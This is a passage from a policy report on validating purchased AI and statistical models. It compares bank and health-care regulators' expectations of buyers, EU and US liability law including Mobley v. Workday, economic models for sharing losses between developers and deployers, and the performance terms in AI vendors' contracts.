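The St. Gallen screening programme shows what the European rules leave open. Switzerland is outside the EU, but suppose an EU programme buys a similar product after August 2028, and the developer states that the product suits Siemens, GE and Philips machines.

Article 10(4) would require the developer's data to take account of all three makes, but it sets no minimum number of Philips images. The developer would have to declare the product's accuracy, but a single figure for all machines could be correct even if the product performed poorly on one make. A strict authority could reasonably insist on a separate figure for each make, because the developer has claimed that the product suits each one. Nothing in the Act prevents that reading, and a future standard could make it explicit. Separate figures would probably have revealed the problem in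 St. Gallen before any hospital bought the product.

Even then, the developer would have shown only that its product works on Philips machines in general. The programme also has its own cancer rate, image settings and radiologists, and no developer can test every combination. The programme could test its own combination, but its duties are to follow the instructions, supply suitable images and monitor the results. If it looked only at the overall recall rate, it might miss the difference between machines for years, and it might not have broken any rule.

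## What do bank supervisors and health authorities expect of a buyer who cannot inspect the model?

General AI laws largely let the deployer decide whether to test a bought model locally. Supervisors in banking and health care are more specific. They usually expect the buyer to check the model even if the developer withholds its code and data, but they differ on what the developer must hand over. American bank supervisors have had written expectations the longest, and they loosened them considerably in April 2026.

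### The 2011 list for banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied validation equally to models a bank builds and models it buys. Under the guidance, people with no stake in the result should generally do the validation, and the bank should review every model at least once a year.

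The guidance itself, OCC (2011), told banks to seek four things from the developer of a model they buy:

- an explanation of the model's components, design and intended use, so that the bank can judge whether it suits its products and risks;
- test results showing that the model works as expected;
- a clear statement of its limitations and assumptions, and of where its use may cause problems;
- continued monitoring after the sale, with disclosure to customers and updates when needed.

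The bank itself was also supposed to find out what data the developer had used, judge how well those data represented the bank's own situation, and compare the model's output with the bank's own outcomes. It needed a plan in case the developer stopped supporting the model. A breast screening programme that followed this list would have asked iCAD how many of its training images came from Philips machines.

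The guidance addressed banks, so a developer that refused to answer broke no rule. Any pressure on developers came from customers who expected to have to explain their purchases to an examiner. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of instructions for examiners, still listed design evidence and test results as things a bank's standards for choosing models may require.

### Checking a model from the outside

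If a bank could not see a model's code, the 2011 guidance suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which require only the ability to run the model. In *sensitivity analysis*, the bank changes the inputs and watches the output. For example, a lender could submit the same loan application several times with different incomes and see whether the score changes sensibly. In *benchmarking*, the bank compares the model's output with that of another model, such as a credit bureau's score.

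Neither method shows whether borrowers repay. In the earlier example of the town whose main employer is about to close, a purchased credit model and a credit bureau's score could agree because both are too optimistic. The OCC warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort".

Of the three methods, only *outcomes analysis*, which compares predictions with what happened, can reveal such a problem directly. But loans can take years to go bad, so the guidance recommended supplementing the slower tests with early-warning measures that begin soon after a bank introduces a model. For example, a lender might count missed payments in the first few months.

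Lenders also see outcomes only for the loans they grant. They can discover that a model approved too many people who later defaulted, but they cannot easily discover that it rejected people who would have repaid unless they lend to some of those people anyway.

Another check in the guidance takes little effort and no help from the developer. Banks were to record each time staff overrode a model and then check whether the staff had been right. If staff often override a model, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

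### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13). Its two-paragraph section on bought models acknowledges that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. The section still calls validation of these products an important part of managing model risk, and says that either the bank or an outside party can do it.

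| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the developer | Bank should require design evidence and expect test results and stated limitations | Bank should understand the design, data and performance, with no list of things to request |
| Developer's data | Bank should assess how well they represent its own situation | Bank should understand them |
| Use beyond the original scope | Bank should verify that it is valid | Bank should consider additional analysis |
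| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Loss of the developer's support | Bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

Under the new text, supervisors still expect banks to monitor bought models and compare their predictions with outcomes. They also generally expect validation before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting how it uses the model.

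Supervisors had good reasons to relax the old rules. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports complaints that the 2011 guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. Checking every minor model once a year takes staff away from the models that could do real damage. The new guidance lets a bank do little more than list and monitor its minor models.

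Dropping the list of evidence is harder to defend. A bank could show the 2011 list to a reluctant seller and explain that its supervisor expected answers. Now it can point only to a general expectation that it will "understand" the model. It is also unfortunate that banks are now expected to consider more analysis for a new use rather than verify that use, because old test results are least reliable when a model is used in a new way.

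The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule on 27 August 2026 that makes it harder to call a practice unsafe or unsound, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). A bank that never tests a bought credit model on its own borrowers is ignoring its supervisors' advice, but they will not criticise it for that alone.

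### Generative AI is left out

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI such as a machine-learned credit score. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems, which include many of the models that buyers find hardest to inspect, such as the large language models that a few companies supply.

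The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. The request was still being planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, including how banks manage their suppliers and whether they can switch a system off. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

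The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, OCC (2026). It calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework suggests that controls should depend on how much harm a failure could cause rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

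The framework also suggests that a bank document a system's intended and excluded uses before using it and again after any material change. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when they rely on other companies' models or on models that change continuously. That could justify more testing or less. Because the framework creates no expectations for banks, they can learn from it what an examiner might ask, but not what answer would be good enough.

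### When a seller will not share information

On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the supervisor of credit unions proposed new guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a seller's short history or inability to share information the bank requests. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what outside companies do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal also drops the 2023 guidance's lists of points for banks to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers.

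The proposal is not final, and even the final version would not be binding. The agencies extended the deadline for comments from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Whether "other factors" can make up for missing information depends on what is missing. If a young company has no long financial history, a bank can reasonably arrange a backup supplier. If the company will not reveal its code, the bank can still test the model on past loans. But if nobody has evidence of how the model performs on borrowers like the bank's own, a backup supplier or a good reputation cannot replace that evidence.

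Banks also have limited power to demand information from suppliers. Many depend on a core provider, a company that runs their basic account systems, and switching is slow and expensive. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the agencies have acknowledged that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks. The agencies proposed supervising core providers more closely, which would put some pressure on them directly.

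The FDIC wants to spare hundreds of banks from asking the same supplier the same questions about security and finances. It is working with trade groups on a standards body that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines on managing outside risks, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a certificate could not show that a credit model built on data from office workers in Chicago works for farmers in Nebraska.

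### What American regulators ask of medical developers

In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI models as medical devices before hospitals can buy them. The manufacturer states the product's intended use and usually shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended testing on data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, and reporting results separately for relevant subgroups.

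FDA review assesses whether a product works for its intended patients in general, not whether it works at a particular hospital. A 2016 law excludes from review certain tools that let clinicians check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. A hospital should therefore find out whether the FDA has reviewed the model it wants to buy, and for what use.

Updates used to be awkward, since a significant change to a device can require a new submission. A law of December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. The plan has three parts:

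1. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the FDA, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance allows both changes that are the same everywhere and changes that adapt a device to a particular site. A plan could therefore let a developer adjust a mammography model for a hospital's machines. The model can also change, with the regulator's approval, after the hospital has tested it, so the hospital needs to know when to retest.

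The FDA has been more cautious about performance after sale. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. It acknowledged that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request created no new duty for manufacturers or hospitals.

A separate federal rule came closest to the banks' 2011 list. From January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supplied with those records. These included the intended use, uses to avoid, how representative the training data were, and the method and results of any external validation. The rule would have helped hospitals considering a tool like Epic's first sepsis model.

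The rule did not cover developers who sold their models separately, and it let a developer report that no external results were available. Such a report, if honest, is still useful to a buyer, because it shows that nobody has done the test. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation, so hospitals would be unwise to rely on it. They can ask for the same information before they buy.

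### What falls on the hospital

American hospitals have a legal duty to limit discrimination from decision tools, but only advice about the tools' accuracy. A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required them, from May 2025, to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The health department said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the hospital had used the tool as the developer intended.

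This duty gives a hospital some reason to examine a bought model. But the hospital must start from the model's inputs, which it may not know unless the developer reveals them. Complying with the duty also would not have revealed the problem in St. Gallen, because the make of an X-ray machine is not a protected trait.

Alaap Shah, a health lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), points out that older laws on discrimination, privacy and professional duties also apply to AI, even when they do not mention it. For example, a tool that influences a doctor's decision may matter in a malpractice case. A local test gives the hospital evidence to show a court, though these laws do not specify which test to run.

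The most direct American advice on testing comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Their September 2025 guidance recommends that hospitals ask developers how they tested a tool, check how well it suits local patients, and monitor it after launch. The guidance is voluntary, and it would have much more influence if the Joint Commission required it for accreditation, but small hospitals would then need help to comply.

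England's health service splits the work more formally. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to identify what could go wrong, reduce the risks and document its reasoning in a safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the organisation that introduces the system to do the same for its own site, where it can draw on the manufacturer's assessment. Both standards cover hazards in general, and neither specifies how many local cases to test or what accuracy the model must reach.

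Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, is the clearest of these authorities about local performance. It says that a CE mark does not necessarily mean a system will work well on an organisation's own patients, equipment or examination protocols. It bases the need for testing on the general duty to provide sound and safe care. It argues that if nobody can explain how a model reaches its results, testing on the organisation's own data becomes a key way to find out how well the model works.

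The directorate allows a hospital to test less if another institution has already validated the system on similar patients, with identical equipment and comparable protocols. The hospital should test more if the system will act with little human involvement, and should repeat all or part of the test whenever the supplier releases an update. If the system does poorly for some group of patients, the hospital must plan how to give that group appropriate care.

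This is sensible advice, especially the condition about identical equipment. A clinic with only Siemens machines could rely partly on another Siemens clinic's results, but a clinic with Philips machines could not. The directorate also addresses whether the buyer may use its own records for the test, a practical obstacle that the American guidance for banks barely touches. Norwegian law can allow this as internal quality assurance, without each patient's consent. If the supplier helps and handles patient data, the buyer and supplier need a data processing agreement first.

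### How the two sectors compare

Bank supervisors and health authorities both leave the local test to the buyer. They differ mainly in how firmly they ask for it and what they demand from the developer.

| Buyer | Who should test locally | What the developer must disclose | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank, 2011 to April 2026 | The bank | Nothing directly, but supervisors told banks to require evidence | The bank relies more on outside checks |
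| US bank since April 2026 | The bank, with no enforceable standard | Nothing directly | The bank must still manage the risk |
| US hospital | The hospital, under voluntary guidance | Evidence to the FDA for reviewed devices, and information to users under the 2024 records rule | The hospital keeps its duties on discrimination and care |
| Norwegian hospital | The hospital, as part of its duty of sound care | Instructions for use under European product rules | The hospital must still make sure the system is safe |

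A developer's refusal to share information never excuses the buyer from testing the model. That is fair to a large bank or hospital, which has enough cases to run its own test, but it works much less well for a small one. Suppose a community bank makes 300 small-business loans a year and 2% of them default. At six defaults a year, the bank would need almost 17 years to collect the 100 needed under the usual rule of thumb.

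That bank depends heavily on the developer's evidence, yet the 2026 guidance largely excludes banks of its size and no longer lists the evidence they should request. The agencies' September proposal offers one remedy, since it would recognise that banks can work together to manage the risks of outside suppliers. Ten such banks that pooled their results would see 60 defaults a year and could reach 100 in 20 months. The pooled result would be a good guide for each bank only if their borrowers were similar.

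## Who should bear the loss when a model fails in a new setting?

Dividing the loss between developer and deployer often prevents more failures than putting it all on one, because each can take precautions the other cannot. Current law divides it only roughly. New EU rules let an injured person claim against the developer without proving carelessness, but they do not cover lost money or discrimination. American courts are still deciding when a developer is liable alongside the employer that uses its software.

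### What an injured person can claim in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software now clearly counts as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

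The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Only people can claim, not organisations. If a mammography model misses a woman's cancer, she might therefore have a claim. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking tool would not, and neither would a bank whose credit model approved too many bad loans. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

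A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the developer presented the product and what uses were reasonably foreseeable. A developer that licenses a mammography model for every make of machine can hardly call its use on Philips machines unforeseeable. The answer is less clear if the instructions exclude Philips machines. The exclusion counts in the developer's favour, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse is foreseeable too. A developer may therefore find it harder to escape liability to a patient than to pass on its duties under the AI Act, where a clear exclusion can be enough.

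The European Parliament and Council also made such cases easier to prove. The claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the developer has to compile from information it already holds. A patient could ask for the model's test results broken down by make of machine, even if the developer had never published them that way. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

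A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence looks weak for most failures in new settings, since a test on a few hundred local cases would often have revealed them. Some EU countries may restrict the defence further.

The developer has to compensate the patient in full even if the hospital contributed to the failure, for example by never testing the model. Whether the developer can recover any of that money from the hospital depends on national law or their contract. The hospital is liable under the directive only if it takes on the manufacturer's role, such as by putting its own name on the product, but the patient may be able to sue it for negligence under national law. No contract can limit the patient's rights under the directive, though the developer and hospital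 are largely free to agree on who finally pays.

### The EU law that never arrived

People with other kinds of loss depend mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove fault. To help them, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

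The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its withdrawal.

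Kokalari's reply is stronger on preventing harm than on compensating people for it. The AI Act imposes duties on developers and deployers, but it does not give a wrongly rejected applicant a right to damages.

### An American case against a developer

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

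Federal law on job discrimination applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent. The surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice shuts out one group much more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says she ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software, and the developer could reply that it had not hired or rejected anyone.

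An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the employer still has enough control because it can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit their output, overrule them or end the contract. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, but it shows how much depends on the deployer, and an employer that can do all these things can also run a local test.

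In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. The law firm Duane Morris reports that in 2026 she rejected most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up the age group and refuse the nationwide classes the applicants also want. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

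Workday argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications are rejected whether or not an employer uses them. It would be useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the features. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained did not include it.

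After more than three years, no court has decided whether the software treated anyone unfairly. But developers can no longer assume that only employers will face such claims. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* describes another case, filed in January 2026 against the developer Eightfold AI, and predicts disputes between developers and employers over who reimburses whom.

### Who can prevent the failure most cheaply?

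The best-known answer comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to put the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is worth the money.

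In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff shifted the emphasis to knowledge by proposing that the loss fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. Under an older idea of fairness, whoever gains from the activity bears the loss.

None of these principles identifies one party to bear the loss when a model moves to a new setting. The developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting, so neither can fully assess alone how well the model suits the setting. Both also benefit, since the developer earns a fee and the deployer saves staff time or hopes for better decisions. Even the cheapest cost avoider can be hard to identify, as an example with invented numbers shows.

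Suppose 40 sites use the same model. The model has a 10% chance of failing at each site, and a failure costs 1,000,000. The developer can run wider tests for 60,000 and repair what it finds, which cuts the chance of failure to 6% at every site. Each site can run a local test for 20,000, which cuts its own chance to 4%. If both test, the chance is 2%.

| Who tests | Chance of failure | Cost of testing per site | Expected loss per site | Total per site |
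|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Developer only | 6% | 1,500 | 60,000 | 61,500 |
| Deployer only | 4% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Both | 2% | 21,500 | 20,000 | 41,500 |

The developer's test costs each site 1,500, or 375 for each percentage point of risk it removes, while the local test costs about 3,300 per point. By that measure the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, yet the local test alone gives a slightly lower total cost than the developer's test alone. Doing both is by far the best option. It saves 18,500 per site compared with the local test alone, or 740,000 across the 40 sites.

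### How to make both of them test

A party will test a model if the test saves that party more than it costs. If the developer bears every loss, its own test is clearly worthwhile, but a deployer would spend 20,000 on a local test and save nothing. If the deployers bear every loss, they will test, but the developer has no direct reason to.

Now suppose the developer bears 40% of each loss and the deployer 60%. If the deployers test, the developer's test cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 2% at 40 sites. This prevents expected losses of 800,000. The developer's share is 320,000, far more than the 60,000 its test costs. If the developer tests, each local test cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 2% and prevents an expected loss of 40,000. The deployer's share is 24,000, more than the 20,000 the local test costs, so each deployer tests too.

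| Developer's share | Deployer's share | What the developer saves by testing (cost 60,000) | What each deployer saves by testing (cost 20,000) | Who tests | Total per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,600,000 | 0 | Developer | 61,500 |
| 60% | 40% | 960,000 | 16,000 | Developer | 61,500 |
| 40% | 60% | 320,000 | 24,000 | Both | 41,500 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 60,000 | Deployers | 60,000 |

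The savings in each row depend on whether the other party tests. In this example, both parties will test if the developer bears more than 7.5% but less than 50% of the loss. The wide range is encouraging because nobody negotiating a real contract would know these probabilities exactly. The deployer needs the larger share because its test is expensive and protects only one site.

Economists call this problem *two-sided moral hazard*, because both parties can end up taking less care when somebody else will pay for the consequences. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed it in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). A buyer with a full warranty has less reason to look after the product, while a seller that gives no warranty has less reason to make it well. A partial warranty gives both some reason to take care.

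Sharing the loss weakens each party's incentive to take precautions, though, because neither receives the full benefit of its own. If the local test cost 38,000 instead of 20,000, it would still be worth running, since it prevents an expected loss of 40,000. But the deployer would run it only if it bore at least 95% of the loss, and the remaining 5% would be too little to make the developer run its own test, so no split would make both parties run their tests.

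Making liability depend on whether the deployer tested can lead both parties to test when splitting the loss by percentage does not. Suppose the developer bears the whole loss unless the deployer skipped the local test, in which case the deployer bears it. Once the developer has tested, a deployer that skips its own test faces an expected loss of 60,000, so it would pay even 38,000 for the test. The developer then bears the remaining losses, which gives it a reason to test as well. This rule requires the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a proper test and to be able to check that it took place.

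### Warranties as evidence of quality

A *warranty* is a contractual promise that a product will be as described, with a remedy if it is not. Besides dividing losses, it can help buyers judge qualities of a product that they cannot inspect, as Sanford Grossman explained in a 1981 article, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A full warranty costs less to offer on a good product because the seller pays out less often. In the example, if no deployer tests, full cover would cost a developer 60,000 per site for a tested model and 100,000 for an untested one. Developers of good models therefore have a reason to offer warranties, and buyers have a reason to be suspicious of developers that refuse.

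Grossman's argument works best when failure depends only on the product and both parties can later agree on whether it failed. Neither condition holds well for a model in a new setting. A careful developer might refuse a warranty because it doesn't know how a hospital configures its scanners, and the parties might disagree about what counts as a case of sepsis. A developer's refusal to warrant a model at an unfamiliar site is therefore weak evidence that the model is bad, though it would be much more worrying if the developer refused to warrant the results of its own tests.

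### When the threat of paying is too weak

The example assumes that somebody always pays for a failure, but often nobody does. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and a patient may not know that the model should have flagged a scan. If only one failure in ten led to a payment, a local test would save a deployer at most 3,600 under the 40/60 split, so no deployer would pay 20,000 for one. The developer's test would still be barely worthwhile, since it would cost 60,000 and save the developer 64,000.

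Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when the parties know more about the risks than a regulator does. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Safety rules have the advantage when those responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that using both is often best.

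Bought models have all of these features. Developers and deployers know more than any regulator about how a model works at a particular site. But many victims never sue, and one defect can cause losses at many sites at once. If 20 of the 40 sites failed together, the developer's 40% share would be 8,000,000. A small company that could not pay that amount would have less reason to prevent the failure than calculated.

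This supports requiring some local testing by law, at least for uses such as hiring, where victims rarely discover the error. But requiring it of every deployer would waste money. In the example, once the developer has tested, a local test is worth its cost only at sites where a failure would cost more than 500,000. A regulator could exempt small deployers or let them share a test, as long as it counted the harm to patients and applicants as well as the deployer's own losses.

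### Should the developer pay first?

The developer can run one test that protects every customer. It also has the training records, can see failures across many sites, and is the only party that can repair the model. Many deployers are too small to test properly, like the community bank that sees six defaults a year.

Liability might also change how developers see their job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think they had the power or responsibility to answer the questions about harm in ethical guidelines. Engineers would have more reason to ask what happens at a customer's site if their employer had to pay for failures there.

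A developer that bore every loss would be insuring hospitals whose equipment and staff it cannot see. It would have to charge for that risk, and unless it could tell careful hospitals from careless ones, the careful ones would pay for the others' mistakes. It might also refuse to sell to unusual sites. That would be sensible where nobody had tested the model, but a rural hospital willing to test it could lose access to a useful product. The developer could avoid some of these problems by covering only hospitals that test the model locally, though it would then no longer bear all the responsibility.

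### Should the deployer pay first?

In *AI and Liability*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, making the deployer liable for its mistakes. A company is liable for mistakes made by the people it hires, so replacing them with software should not free it from liability. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to prefer AI even where it did the job worse. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

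This argument is convincing about what the deployer owes its customers. A traveller knows the airline but may not know who built the chatbot. The deployer also chooses where to use the model and can switch it off. But the ruling did not decide whether a deployer could recover the money from a developer. Schneier's other main example, a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, cannot settle that question either, because Google both builds and deploys the system.

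If deployers bore all the losses, they would have to persuade developers to test more widely. In the example, the developer's test is worth 20,000 to each deployer that has already tested locally. No single deployer would pay the 60,000 it costs, but any four could profitably split the bill. Deployers could also pay more for a well-tested model, but only if they could check the developer's claims.

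Some failures are also hard to see from one site. If hiring software slightly disadvantaged older applicants, an employer with 50 applications might never notice. A developer with results from hundreds of employers could detect the disadvantage if it knew the applicants' ages.

### Can they divide the loss by who controls what?

Lawyers who write technology contracts often recommend splitting the risk. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes that the vendor bear the risks of producing an AI-made product and the customer bear the risks of using it. For example, the vendor should pay for a security flaw in code it wrote, but the customer should bear the risk of running that code in an untested environment. The proposal covers work that a vendor makes with AI, such as code and reports, but the principle could also apply to a bought model.

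This works well when one party plainly caused the problem, but much less well when a model fails in a new setting, because the failure comes from the combination of model and setting. In St. Gallen, the developer may have used too few Philips images, and the screening programme used the model on Philips machines without discovering the gap. The developer's part looks like a production fault, and the programme's part looks like use in an untested environment. The parties can avoid this dispute if they agree before the sale which settings the developer's evidence covers and who will test the others.

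A contract can also fix each party's share of losses in advance. A court that decides shares afterwards can consider what each party did, as under Colorado's new law on discrimination, which assigns liability by relative fault. Fixed shares are cruder, but they let each party know before deployment what a failure would cost it, and they avoid some of the expense of proving who was more at fault.

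An injured person should not have to wait while the developer and deployer argue over who pays. Under the EU's product liability directive, if several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Applying the same rule to developers and deployers would protect victims and still let the two parties agree on a split that encourages both to test. However, if the developer went bankrupt, a hospital that deployed the model could have to pay the developer's share.

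### Longer supply chains and weaker buyers

Many products involve more than two companies. An employer might buy hiring software that relies on another firm's language model. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved or what they are doing. The employer may not know which language model the software uses, and the model's developer may not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

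Dividing losses among more companies also weakens each one's reason to take care. In the example, the deployer will test only if it bears at least half of the loss, which leaves at most half for all the companies further up the chain. The developer would stop testing if its share fell below 7.5%. In a long chain, each company therefore needs specific duties as well as a share of the loss.

Bargaining power may matter more than any of these principles. A large developer can offer a small clinic standard terms that leave the clinic with nearly all the risk. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that software vendors sell a licence and then pass the risk to the customer. Sweeney, whose consultancy advises small and medium-sized companies, wants part of the vendor's payment to depend on agreed results.

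In theory, even a monopolist has a reason to offer an efficient split of the loss. Moving from a contract where the deployer bears the whole loss to a 40/60 split saves 18,500 per site, so a developer could raise its price by most of that and still leave the clinic better off. But the clinic would agree to the higher price only if it understood how much risk the new terms removed. A buyer that does not know whether the chance of failure is 10% or 2% will tend to choose the cheaper offer, so a developer that offers better terms may lose the sale.

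The law could require developers to disclose test results in a form that buyers can compare, and stop them from excluding liability for claims about their own tests. Banning every transfer of risk to the deployer would go too far, since it would remove the deployer's reason to test. Small developers may also need protection. The European Parliament and Council allow a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a product to agree not to seek repayment from that company. The injured person can still claim from either of them. Such an agreement gives the small company less reason to find its own defects, so the manufacturer should test the software before agreeing.

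## What do AI contracts promise about performance today?

The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, promise nothing about how accurate their models will be for a particular customer. Lawyers have drafted clauses that would promise buyers more, but many leave important details blank, such as the required accuracy and the cases used to measure it. A buyer has to fill these in and persuade the developer to sign.

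### Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get its models "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate or complete, or that the service is fit for a particular purpose. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its use, decide where a person should review them, and warn its own users to check factual statements.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for its use. OpenAI does warrant that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This warranty would help a customer if the documentation gave an error rate for the customer's task, but a rate measured on OpenAI's own test questions would not cover the customer's cases.

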